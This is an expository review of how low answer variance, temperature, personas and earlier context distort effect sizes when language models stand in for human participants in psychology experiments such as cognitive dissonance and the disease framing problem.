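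Human answers vary for two reasons: people differ from one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day. In terms of variance (the square of the standard deviation),

total variance = variance between people + variance within a person

If a model behaves like one consistent respondent, its answers across repeated calls contain only the variance within a person. If two-thirds of the human variance lies between people, a model that copied one person perfectly would have √(1/3), or 58 percent, of the human standard deviation. Even if its raw difference were correct, its d would be 1.7 times too large.

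A single base model learns from text by a huge number of people, so in principle its probabilities could match the spread of people's answers. In many experiments, though, the models put nearly all the probability on one typical reply. Chat training is one suspected cause.

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) report an extreme case in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* They asked GPT-3.5 how a doctor would rate the efficacy of a medicine, from 1 to 7, after a trial with 100 patients. One wording mentioned the 70 patients who improved, and the other mentioned the 30 who didn't. In eleven trials per wording, GPT-3.5 answered 5 every time to the positive version and 4 every time to the negative one. People averaged 5.2 and 4.6, a d of about 0.85. For GPT-3.5, d is undefined because its answers to each wording didn't vary.

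The raw difference is also larger in the model, at 1 point against 0.6 in people, but this may not mean that the model reacts more strongly to the wording. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers 5 in 80 percent of calls and 4 in the rest under the positive wording, and the reverse under the negative wording. Its averages are 4.8 and 4.2, so the raw difference is 0.6, as in people. At temperature 0.25, the same model would average almost exactly 5 and 4. The raw difference rises to 0.99, the standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.06, and d rises from 1.5 to about 16. On a scale of whole numbers, concentrating on the likeliest answer can therefore enlarge the raw difference as well as shrink the spread. It can also remove an effect. Both human averages round to 5, so a model that always gave the rounded human average would show no difference between the wordings.

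The wording of the question may also have reduced the variation in GPT-3.5's answers. People had to imagine being the doctor, whereas GPT-3.5 had to say how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine, which encourages a single best guess.

GPT-3.5's answers varied much more in another of Suri and colleagues' tasks. It had to generate a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200, and then estimate how many books a bartender in Memphis owns. Its estimates averaged 21 with the low range and 106 with the high range, compared with 23 and 81 for people, and their spread was about 93 percent of the human spread. GPT-3.5's d was about 1.6 times as large as people's, nearly all because the difference between its two averages was larger. The size of that gap in d is uncertain with only 30 answers per condition, but low variation can't explain it.

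### The "correct answer" effect

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times on each of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which psychologists repeated 28 published studies with thousands of participants. In six of the 14, at least 99 percent of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which made the planned analysis impossible. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responds to matters of opinion as if they had a right answer. The temperature was 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so they were already that narrow before sampling.

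Where the answers did vary slightly, the effect could be enormous. In one study, participants judge how generous someone is for giving either a scarf that is expensive for a scarf or a coat that is cheap for a coat. People find the scarf more generous, even though the coat costs more.

| | People (Many Labs 2) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the scarf (SD) | 5.50 (0.89) | 5.97 (0.16) |
| Average for the coat (SD) | 4.61 (1.34) | 3.99 (0.26) |
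| Raw difference | 0.89 | 1.98 |
| Combined standard deviation | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| Cohen's d | 0.78 | 9.25 |

GPT-3.5's d is almost twelve times the human one because its averages are 2.2 times as far apart and its standard deviation is 5.3 times smaller. Dividing the difference between its averages by the human standard deviation would give a d of 1.74, so low variation accounts for most of the exaggeration here.

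Other effects could not be detected because every answer was the same. People are more willing to drive to a distant shop for a discount on a cheap item than for the same discount on an expensive one (49 against 32 percent in Many Labs 2). GPT-3.5 chose to make the trip in all 1,040 runs, so it showed no difference between the conditions.

Some of the missing variation appeared when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options. Asked for its political orientation, GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6 percent of runs. With the options reversed, it chose strongly liberal in 99.3 percent. In both cases, its usual answer was the last option on the list. Randomising the order would have made the sample look deeply divided, but only because of how the options were arranged. Six of the nine "correct answers" that Park and colleagues checked in this way stayed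 the same.

Questions that do have a correct answer can produce the same uniformity. Aher and colleagues had models simulate people estimating obscure quantities. On the five questions they took from a study with people, the median estimate was exactly right and the interquartile range was zero for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version that Park and colleagues tested, so at least the middle half of the simulated people gave the exact figure. Earlier models did this less, and Aher and colleagues suspect the cause is the training that makes models more truthful. If simulated participants already know the answer, an experiment that tries to sway their estimates has little room to change them.

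### Turning up the temperature

If low variation inflates d, a higher temperature should bring it down. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* tested this with four models on the same 14 studies. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effects were larger than 4, and the largest was about 21.6. In Qwen 2, a small open model, the size of d for the scarf and the coat fell from 15.74 at temperature 0.1 to 1.84 at 0.5, 1.16 at 1.0 and 0.79 at 1.5.

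The last value is almost identical to the human 0.78, probably by luck. GPT-4o still had a d of 8.69 at temperature 1, so no single setting works for every model. A high temperature also makes all the options more equally likely, which pulls the averages towards the middle of the scale. This shrinks both the raw difference and d, for reasons unrelated to how people answer. At temperature 1.5, Qwen gave usable answers for only five of the 14 studies.

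Temperature can also make almost no difference. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, simulated sellers with the demographic profiles of real participants chose a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept in an auction, between 0 and 100. The standard deviation of prices was 23.2 for humans, 11.7 for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results were similar at every temperature from 0 to 1. Temperatures in this range change little when one answer already has nearly all the probability.

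*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* uses nine operations-management experiments to show that a model can pass a significance test and still give unrealistic answers. The larger models reproduced most of the human test results. The paper also reports the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, a model's answers would have to move to match the human distribution. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, the mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70 percent of this distance in four experiments, while wrong averages contributed more in two. When ordering stock for a high-profit product, people chose a wide range of quantities, while even the strongest models gave only a few.

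Tuning the temperature and related settings reduced the distance by 12 to 76 percent for a medium-sized Qwen model. The best settings differed between experiments, and finding them required the human data that a simulation is supposed to replace. Above a temperature of 1.5, runs often failed to produce usable numbers.

These experiments also include an effect that was smaller in the models than in people. When demand is stable, forecasters do best not to adjust to their latest error at all, but people adjusted by 59 percent of it, compared with 36 percent for Llama and 16 percent for GPT-4. This percentage isn't divided by the spread of the answers, so answers that vary little can't inflate it.

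### Adding personas

How much variety personas add depends on the question. Park and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer as people with random combinations of gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education. All 982 simulated people still said it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. When Aher and colleagues simulated this game, by contrast, changing only the players' names made a large difference. Simulated men accepted an offer of $2 from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 percent of the time. Human studies don't consistently find such a gap, so extra variation is not necessarily realistic.

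Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, gave several models personas that included personality traits as well as demographic details. In pilot results on studies from Many Labs 2, the personas increased the average variance of the answers by a factor of 2.4. The share of studies in which the models agreed with the human replication rose from 7.7 to 37.5 percent.

| Agreement with Many Labs 2 | Without personas | With personas |
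|---|---|---|
| All selected studies | 7.7% | 37.5% |
| Studies that replicated in people | 16.7% | 55.6% |
| Studies that did not replicate in people | 0% | 14.3% |

The improvement is large but based on few studies. The percentages are consistent with 1 of 13 studies without personas and 6 of 16 with them, so the two conditions probably don't cover the same set of studies. Agreement also stayed very low where people had shown no effect, much like the false positives in the 156 experiments.

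Making the variance 2.4 times as large makes the standard deviation only 1.55 times as large, which would lower d by about a third if the raw difference stayed the same. In the scarf study, the variance would have to grow about 28-fold to match people's.

### Choice shares that cross the halfway line

When there are two options, less noise in the judgment behind each choice raises the majority option's share, as a low temperature does. The face results fit this pattern, since the same option has the majority among both people (63 percent) and GPT-4o's answers (88 percent). If everyone had the same slight preference and no noise, the preferred option's share would be 100 percent.

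Less variation between answers doesn't explain some of Park and colleagues' results. In Many Labs 2, 71 percent of people thought it permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Less variation would have moved this towards 100 percent, but only 36 percent of GPT-3.5's runs agreed. Similarly, 32 percent of people would make the trip for the discount on the expensive item, so a model that always gave the majority answer would never choose the trip, but GPT-3.5 chose it every time.

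Low variation between answers cannot reverse an effect. People rated a student as slightly more likely to be called on in class after failing to prepare than after preparing, with averages of 4.58 and 4.14. GPT-3.5's averages were 1.99 for the unprepared student and 4.75 for the prepared one. The narrow spread of its answers helped produce a d of −2.49, but d was negative because its averages were in the opposite order from people's.

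## Attitude change after writing a one-sided essay

Low variation between answers accounts for much of the exaggeration in the face ratings. In an earlier experiment by Lehr and Banaji, reported with colleagues in *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025), the model's average answers also moved a long way. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin and then rated him. Its ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by a Cohen's d of 4.18. Lehr and his co-authors see this as a counterpart of cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have studied in people since the 1950s. Critics think the essay influenced the ratings simply because it was still part of the conversation.

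### Cognitive dissonance in people

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people relieve it by changing one of the thoughts. For example, a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous may start to doubt the evidence.

The most common test is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to argue for something they oppose and then measure their attitude. A student who opposes higher tuition fees might write arguments in favour of them and afterwards report being less opposed. According to the theory, this should happen mainly when the student feels free to refuse. A student who was ordered to write the essay can explain it by the order, but one who agreed freely has to resolve the contradiction in another way, such as by changing their attitude.

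Daryl Bem's self-perception theory makes the same prediction without assuming that the writer feels any discomfort. Bem proposed that people infer their views from their own behavior, much as an outsider would. An essay they chose to write is therefore better evidence of their views than one they were told to write.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses, with average effects of d = 0.81 and d = 0.51. Some classic studies found much larger effects. In one from 1983, students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus, and the effect was d = 2.40, but each group had only ten people.

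Vaidis and colleagues ran a much larger test based on that study, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Most wrote essays arguing for higher tuition fees and rated the idea from 1 to 9. The average rating was 2.60 among those reminded that they could refuse and 2.66 among those simply told to write (d = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04), so having a choice had no detectable effect. Students who argued for the increase favoured it significantly more than students who wrote about something neutral, which suggests that writing the essay changed their attitudes.

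The reminder did make people feel freer to decline (6.50 versus 4.44 on a nine-point scale). Still, 4.44 is close to the middle, so many people in the other group may not have felt forced. A harsher order might have produced a difference.

### The Putin experiment

In their first study, Lehr and colleagues collected 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. Each was about 600 words long. They told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that they already had enough of one kind and needed more of the other. Experiments with people often use the same technique.

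The researchers then announced an unrelated task. They told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay and to give its true perceptions, drawing on its broad knowledge. It rated Putin from 1 to 7 on how good a leader he is, how good he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary he is. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer couldn't affect another. Its ratings differed from the control by d = 2.16 after a favourable essay and d = 1.80 after a critical one.

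The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half offered GPT-4o a choice, as before. In the other half, the request required GPT-4o to write a particular essay and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

| | Apparent choice | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after a favourable essay (SD) | 1.24 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.41) |
| Average score after the control essay (SD) | 0.01 (0.50) | −0.10 (0.53) |
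| Average score after a critical essay (SD) | −1.08 (0.68) | −0.91 (0.65) |
| Gap between favourable and critical | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Cohen's d for that gap | 4.18 | 3.23 |

These scores combine the four questions. Lehr and colleagues standardised them within GPT-4o's data, so one unit is the standard deviation of its scores across all 900 conversations, not a point on the seven-point scale. Standardising doesn't change d, but it hides how many points the ratings moved, which readers would need to compare the shift with people's.

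### Large shift or small spread

The ratings on the original scale show where the 4.18 comes from. The table covers the conversations with apparent choice. Its last column divides the raw difference by an estimate of the human standard deviation instead of GPT-4o's. That estimate is about 1.46 on a seven-point scale, converted from about 1.95 on the nine-point scale in the 39-laboratory replication.

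| | Favourable essay | Control | Critical essay | Raw difference, favourable minus critical | GPT-4o's SD | d | Difference in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good leader | 4.55 | 3.83 | 3.10 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 2.95 | 1.00 |
| Good for Russia | 4.37 | 2.85 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 3.53 | 1.42 |
| Economic policies | 5.18 | 4.35 | 3.92 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 0.86 |
| Visionary | 5.27 | 5.18 | 4.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 0.53 |

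None of the four questions has a d as high as 4.18. They average 2.57, and the combined score has a larger d because random variation in four separate answers partly cancels out. With the human spread, the average falls to 0.95. The headline figure is therefore roughly

4.18 ≈ 0.95 × 2.7 × 1.6

where 0.95 is the shift in human standard deviations, 2.7 is the effect of GPT-4o's small spread, and 1.6 is the effect of combining the questions.

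The human benchmark is rough because it comes from students' opinions of tuition fees. Most of the students were strongly opposed, so their ratings cluster at the bottom of the scale. How much opinions of Putin vary might depend on the population.

A shift of 0.95 human standard deviations still isn't small, but it is the difference between ratings after a favourable essay and ratings after a critical one. Compared with the control, the favourable essay moved ratings by about 0.54 and the critical one by about 0.41. Lehr said in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* that people's views of a public figure don't typically move as much as GPT-4o's did after 600 words. That may be right, but no group of people did the Putin experiment, so the raw shifts can't be compared directly with human ones.

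Psychologists have traditionally compared people who chose to write an essay with people who were told to write the same one. For GPT-4o, this comparison gives a d of 0.98 after favourable essays and 0.25 after critical ones. These values are roughly in line with the two meta-analytic averages, 0.51 and 0.81, but far above the −0.03 in the large replication, which is the best recent test. By this measure, GPT-4o looks about as sensitive to choice as people did in the older literature, and more sensitive than they did in the replication.

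One of the twelve pilot studies shows how misleading d can be. When GPT-4o rated how good Putin is for Russia, d was 5.9 if it had been ordered to write the essay and 18.8 if it had apparently been given a choice. The raw difference in ratings grew only from 2.4 to 2.9 points. Most of the rest of the increase in d came from ratings that hardly varied, with just 15 conversations per condition.

### The pull of earlier text

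A model's predictions depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so 600 words of praise for Putin make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, after the text a model can process at once. Telling the model to ignore the essay adds an instruction but leaves the essay in the context window.

The results when GPT-4o had no choice of essay suggest that the pull of earlier text causes much of the shift. The gap between favourable and critical essays was 2.32 with a choice and 1.76 without one, or about three-quarters as large. Dissonance theory predicts little change without a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that a second process, such as this pull, may be at work.

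They also point out that human studies rarely find a shift without choice. But in the 39-laboratory replication, students' attitudes were about the same whether or not they were given a choice. So a shift without choice doesn't show that GPT-4o behaves differently from people. It does count against dissonance as the explanation, in GPT-4o and perhaps in people too.

GPT-4o's starting point is a further problem for dissonance. In the human experiments, people argue against their own view, but after the control essay GPT-4o rated Putin as a leader at 3.8, close to the neutral 4. On his value for Russia it was already negative, at about 2.8. A critical essay still lowered that rating by about 0.56 points, with or without a choice, although it contradicted nothing. The pull of earlier text explains this easily. (People's attitudes may also harden when they argue for what they already believe,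 but that isn't dissonance either.)

The size of the pull can be estimated for the leadership question. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 read each essay and judge, on the same seven-point scale, how good a leader its author thought Putin was. If GPT-4o's later rating is a mixture of its usual rating and the position of the essay, then

rating = (1 − w) × usual rating + w × essay's position

where w is the weight of the essay.

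| | Usual rating | Essay's position | Rating afterwards | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, apparent choice | 3.83 | 6.55 | 4.55 | 0.27 |
| Critical, apparent choice | 3.83 | 1.19 | 3.10 | 0.28 |
| Favourable, under orders | 3.72 | 6.42 | 4.22 | 0.19 |
| Critical, under orders | 3.72 | 1.05 | 3.24 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o's attitude moved a little under a fifth of the way towards the essay's position when it was told which side to argue, and a little over a quarter of the way when it had apparently chosen the side itself. These fractions were nearly the same whichever side the essay argued. They describe the pattern but don't explain why offering a choice increases the essay's effect.

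In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues tested the effect of earlier text more directly. They found that an essay's positive or negative slant affected GPT-4o's evaluations regardless of who had written it. If someone else's essay can shift the model's evaluations, the shift doesn't require the model to reconcile its opinion with its own behaviour.

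In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice effect is a separate finding and offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. They also deny treating GPT-4o as a person, since they had described its behaviour as mimicry and denied that it showed sentience. But the original paper also concludes that GPT-4o has developed a functional analog of a sense of self. The case for that conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice effect, because the influence of earlier text can explain an attitude shift without a choice effect.

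### What the offer of a choice changes

Offering a choice might lead to better essays, which would then have more influence. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin on the author's view of him, how positively the essay portrayed him, its clarity, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find it. Controlling for these ratings reduced the choice effect only from 0.563 to 0.528, in standardised units of the combined score.

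This makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but the check is limited. The essays' clarity ratings averaged about 6.9 out of 7, so they could hardly distinguish one essay from another. The critical essays are better evidence for the authors' interpretation, because those written with apparent choice were slightly milder than those written under orders, yet were followed by harsher ratings. A cleaner test would place the same essay after both versions of the request, which is impossible with people but easy with a model, because a researcher can edit its earlier turns.

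The two requests also differ in more than the amount of choice. The one offering a choice is polite, mentions both kinds of essay and explains what the researchers need, while the command is insistent. In the last pilot, Lehr and colleagues removed the choice more mildly by telling GPT-4o that they had randomly assigned it a particular essay. The gap between favourable and critical essays was 73 percent wider with apparent choice than after a command, but only 32 percent wider than after random assignment.

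Lehr and colleagues suggest that a command makes the lack of choice more obvious. The forceful wording could also have had a separate effect. The difference between the two wordings is uncertain because each condition had about 20 conversations.

The instruction to ignore the essay also made a difference. Apparent choice widened the gap by 15 percent in a pilot without the instruction and by 58 percent in the next pilot, which included it. The researchers had suspected that GPT-4o was trying to please them, especially after a command, which it might take as a sign that they admired or disliked Putin. They asked for its true perceptions to remove this influence. The result fits their explanation, but the pilots were small, and the researchers chose the wording that showed the choice effect more clearly.

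The essays had a large effect in all twelve pilots, but the evidence for a choice effect was inconclusive in three. The main study was preregistered and had 900 conversations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It doesn't show how much the effect depends on the particular wording.

### Inference about the author

Apparent choice could matter even if GPT-4o has nothing like a drive for consistency. A reader who wants to know what an essay's author thinks should take into account whether the author had a choice. In terms of odds,

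odds after reading = odds before × P(essay | admirer) / P(essay | critic)

When people are ordered to write an essay favourable to Putin, nearly all of his admirers and critics comply, so the essay barely changes the odds that its author is an admirer. Suppose that, given a choice, 90 percent of admirers would write it but only 45 percent of critics. The essay would then double those odds.

A model that has learned to continue text plausibly could learn from ordinary writing that people who volunteer an argument tend to express similar views later, and that people who argue under orders do so less reliably. This resembles Bem's account of how people infer their own attitudes. The explanation requires the model to keep track of the character whose words it is producing, which is a much weaker assumption than a sense of self. It can't explain why the model's stated attitude also shifts when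 it is ordered to write the essay, but the influence of earlier text on what the model writes next can.

The results for individual questions offer some support for Lehr and colleagues. GPT-4o started out negative about Putin's value for Russia, and apparent choice strengthened only the effect of favourable essays on that rating. It started out slightly positive about his economic policy, and there choice strengthened only the effect of critical essays. On leadership, where it was nearly neutral, choice strengthened both effects. Dissonance theory predicts this pattern, because choice should matter only when the essay goes against the author's view. The fourth question doesn't fit, because GPT-4o started out rating Putin as visionary, yet choice did not noticeably increase the effect of critical essays. The pattern also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, since a stronger pull from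 the essay would move ratings further when the essay is further from the starting point.

### Learned knowledge of the experiment

GPT-4o may also have learned how the experiment is supposed to turn out. Most psychology textbooks cover cognitive dissonance, and Lehr and colleagues took their choice instruction from standard human studies. A model that associates this wording with greater attitude change could reproduce the result. GPT-4o's choice effect is closer to the textbook account than to the 39-laboratory replication.

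But the textbook account also says that attitudes change little when people are ordered to write the essay, and GPT-4o's changed a great deal under orders. Recall of the textbook therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it could add to the influence of earlier text. Versions of the experiment with an unfamiliar task and no standard phrases would help separate the two. The pilots changed the essay topic to the Chinese and Egyptian presidents but kept the familiar procedure.

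*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) provides some evidence against automatic recall. It describes simulations of classic attitude-change experiments in Concordia, a software framework for simulating people with language models. The simulated people showed the expected patterns when the researchers built in a decision procedure based on one of the theories, but a minimal version without one showed no attitude change in any condition. Knowledge of dissonance in the training data was evidently not enough there. The contrast with GPT-4o's large shifts also suggests the set-up matters a great deal.

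### Evidence from other models and tasks

Lehr and colleagues collected their data through the ChatGPT website in October and early November 2024, with one replacement batch in January 2025. In a pilot through OpenAI's programming interface, GPT-4o refused to answer the questions after control essays so often that they couldn't use those answers. Its ratings on the website also seemed to differ between accounts and days, so they ran the conversations in sets, one per condition, with each set in the same account on the same day. This protects the comparison between conditions, but GPT-4o's results may not carry over to another product or model.

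Related experiments show that a model's earlier answer can influence whether it changes its mind. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice, and could then change their answer. In one experiment, they changed it in 17.2 percent of cases when their first answer was visible and 33.2 percent when it was hidden. The information needed to answer was in the conversation in both conditions, so the difference can't come from a general preference for text in the conversation over knowledge from training. This is some evidence that a model's own answer has a special influence, although sticking to an answer isn't the same as changing an attitude to fit an essay.

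How much a text changes a model's position also depends on the model and the subject. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) measured how far four models changed their position on 12 health claims when given conflicting evidence. Some changed much more than others, but none changed noticeably on clearly false claims. Whether Putin is a good leader is a matter of judgement, so a model's rating of him is probably easier to shift with an essay.

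## Choices that change with gain or loss wording

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin varied so little that a moderate shift produced a very large d. Experiments that compare the shares choosing each of two options avoid this distortion. The best-known is the disease problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Language models tend to show the same effect as people on this problem, and it is often much larger.

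### The disease problem in people

An unusual disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programs to fight it. Half of them read about gains:

- Program A: "200 people will be saved."
- Program B: a one-third chance of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

The other half read about losses:

- Program C: "400 people will die."
- Program D: a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

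Programs A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. But 72 percent of participants chose the safe option under the gain wording, and 22 percent did under the loss wording. The framing gap, the first share minus the second, was 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts slightly less than the one before. They later estimated that the value of a gain or loss of size x grows roughly as x^0.88. The gamble's value relative to the safe option is then

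gains: (⅓ × 600^0.88) / 200^0.88 ≈ 0.88

losses: (⅔ × 600^0.88) / 400^0.88 ≈ 0.95

Ignoring the theory's adjustment of probabilities, the gamble is about 12 percent less attractive than the sure gain but about 5 percent less painful than the sure loss, so both preferences are mild. But Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that the theory doesn't account for errors, so strictly speaking it predicts that everyone takes the sure gain and nobody takes the sure loss. In the original experiment, about a quarter of participants chose the other option.

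Later studies found a smaller version of the same effect. Kühberger reports a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used problems like the disease problem, and a 2022 study that varied the topic, the numbers and the probabilities. *Online panels in social science research* gives results for four groups of online participants. The largest sample comes from *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, an international survey from the first months of the pandemic.

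| Evidence from people | Safe choice, gain wording | Safe choice, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (1981) | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Meta-analysis (1999) | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| Study with varied scenarios (2022) | – | – | about 26 points |
| Four online groups | 64–74% | 37–43% | 23–33 points |
| Pandemic survey (2020) | 66% | 37% | 30 points |

The pandemic may have enlarged the effect a little. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) analysed 88,181 of the survey's participants in 47 countries and found a d of 0.69. The first Many Labs project, which repeated the experiment in 36 samples before the pandemic, found a comparable d of 0.60. A d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 27 percentage points when the two shares are equally far from 50 percent.

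A reasonable human benchmark is therefore 22 to 33 points, about half the original gap. This range is approximate because the effect depends on the experiment's design. Kühberger cites average effects from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91 for different kinds of framing experiment, so a model is still best compared with people who saw the same scenarios.

### Six models and four scenarios

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) found that GPT-3 chose the gamble far more often under the loss wording with the original probabilities.

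Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from six newer models, which answered without deliberate reasoning. Each choice came from a new conversation at temperature 1.0, and the order of the two options was random. The scenarios involved 600 people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 units of city equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always saved a third of the total, and the gamble saved everything or nothing.

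In the original set, the outbreak and the fund had gain wording, while the storm and the wildfire had loss wording. A model that was more willing to gamble with equipment than with lives would therefore have seemed to respond to the wording. To prevent this, Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of each scenario with the same facts and the opposite wording. In the mirrored outbreak, for example, the safe option meant that 400 people would die for certain. Their main comparison uses both sets, so every topic counts equally under both wordings.

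A model could sometimes read up to two, three or four information cards about the options before choosing. The table gives the shares of safe choices without cards, then the framing gap at each card limit.

| Model | Safe choice, gain wording | Safe choice, loss wording | Gap, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
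| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

(Chandramouli and Gernand calculated the gaps before rounding.)

Without cards, the gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points. Five of the six models had gaps above the human benchmark range, and Gemini's fell within it. The choice of benchmark matters, because GPT-4o's gap would be smaller than people's if compared with the original 50 points.

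Gemini's 27 points also understate how strongly the wording affected it. It chose the safe option 97 percent of the time under gain wording, so that share could hardly rise further. Cohen's h, an effect size for two shares, allows for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 100 percent:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By this measure, Gemini's effect is about 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the meta-analysis of human studies and 0.6 for the pandemic survey.

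The mirrored versions rule out topic as the main cause, because without cards every model had a gap of at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios. The exact size of a gap is less certain. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the original scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, the gap without cards varied across versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

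### Why the student comparison is only exploratory

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards in each. When they opened at most one card, students chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording, a difference of 19 points (95 percent interval, 8 to 30).

That is close to the human yardstick, but it doesn't measure framing alone. Students never saw the mirrored versions, so the wording always changed together with the topic. They also saw the two gain scenarios first and the two loss scenarios last, when they may have been tired. And they chose how many cards to open. They opened at most one card in 28 percent of the gain decisions but 54 percent of the loss decisions, so the two groups compared to get the 19 points may differ in other ways.

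Pooling all 792 decisions removes the problem of self-selected cards and gives shares of 67 and 56 percent, a gap of about 11 points. This gap still mixes the effect of wording with those of topic and order, and many of these students had read several cards. But it suggests that leaving out the students who read more did not make the 19-point gap too small.

### What happened when the models could read more

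Each scenario had seven cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who would be affected. A model chose cards by name, read them, and then picked an option. With two cards, the gap was smaller in all six models. But only two of the 18 gaps with cards were clearly below 10 points, the practical threshold Chandramouli and Gernand had set.

The gap can shrink even if a model remains just as sensitive to wording. Most of the added details, such as a two-week delay or unknown side effects, counted against the gamble. If these push a model towards the safe option under both wordings, the gap shrinks because the share choosing that option under gain wording is already near 100 percent and can barely rise. The cards also changed the format, because a model had to choose what to read before answering instead of answering at once.

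The cards could also have reduced the effect by showing both wordings. The benefits card described what each program would save, and the worst-case card described what it could lose. Kühberger cites an experiment in which the effect disappeared when people read that 200 would be saved and 400 would die. Showing both wordings didn't remove the effect in GPT-4o-mini. At the four-card limit, it opened the worst-case card in 95 percent of runs and the benefits card in 86 percent, so it opened both in at least 81 percent. Across all runs at this limit, including those with paraphrased scenarios, the gap was still 58 points.

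Under loss wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option 60 percent of the time with two cards and 34 percent with four, even though most of the card text favoured that option. Qwen3's rate fell from 97 to 90 percent. More context can therefore increase a framing gap as well as reduce it.

In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the mirrored outbreak, the one scenario that mentioned deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose its safe option in 73 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 66 percent, compared with at least 96 percent in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps with cards are 3 points or less. The mention of deaths may have caused this, or the models may have recognised a scenario very similar to the published disease problem. Recognition doesn't seem to strengthen the effect in people, since Rachev and colleagues found a smaller framing effect among participants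 who knew the problem.

### How a small preference becomes a near-unanimous choice

These gaps are differences between shares, so low spread on a rating scale can't explain them. But less variation in the answers still raises the majority option's share, as in the face comparisons. This widens the gap when the two wordings favour different options.

Suppose that participants' preferences for the safe option follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σ, which covers variation both between people and within a person. Anyone whose preference is above zero chooses the safe option, so

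share choosing the safe option = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the same bell-curve share as in the face comparisons. The human shares from the meta-analysis, 63 and 41 percent, correspond to m/σ of 0.33 under gain wording and −0.23 under loss wording. These preferences are weak on average, and the wording shifts them by only about half a standard deviation.

Calling one model repeatedly takes away the differences between people. If the average preferences stay the same and only σ falls, the shares move apart:

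| Variation compared with people | Safe choice, gain wording | Safe choice, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 63% | 41% | 22 points |
| Half | 75% | 32% | 42 points |
| One third | 84% | 25% | 59 points |
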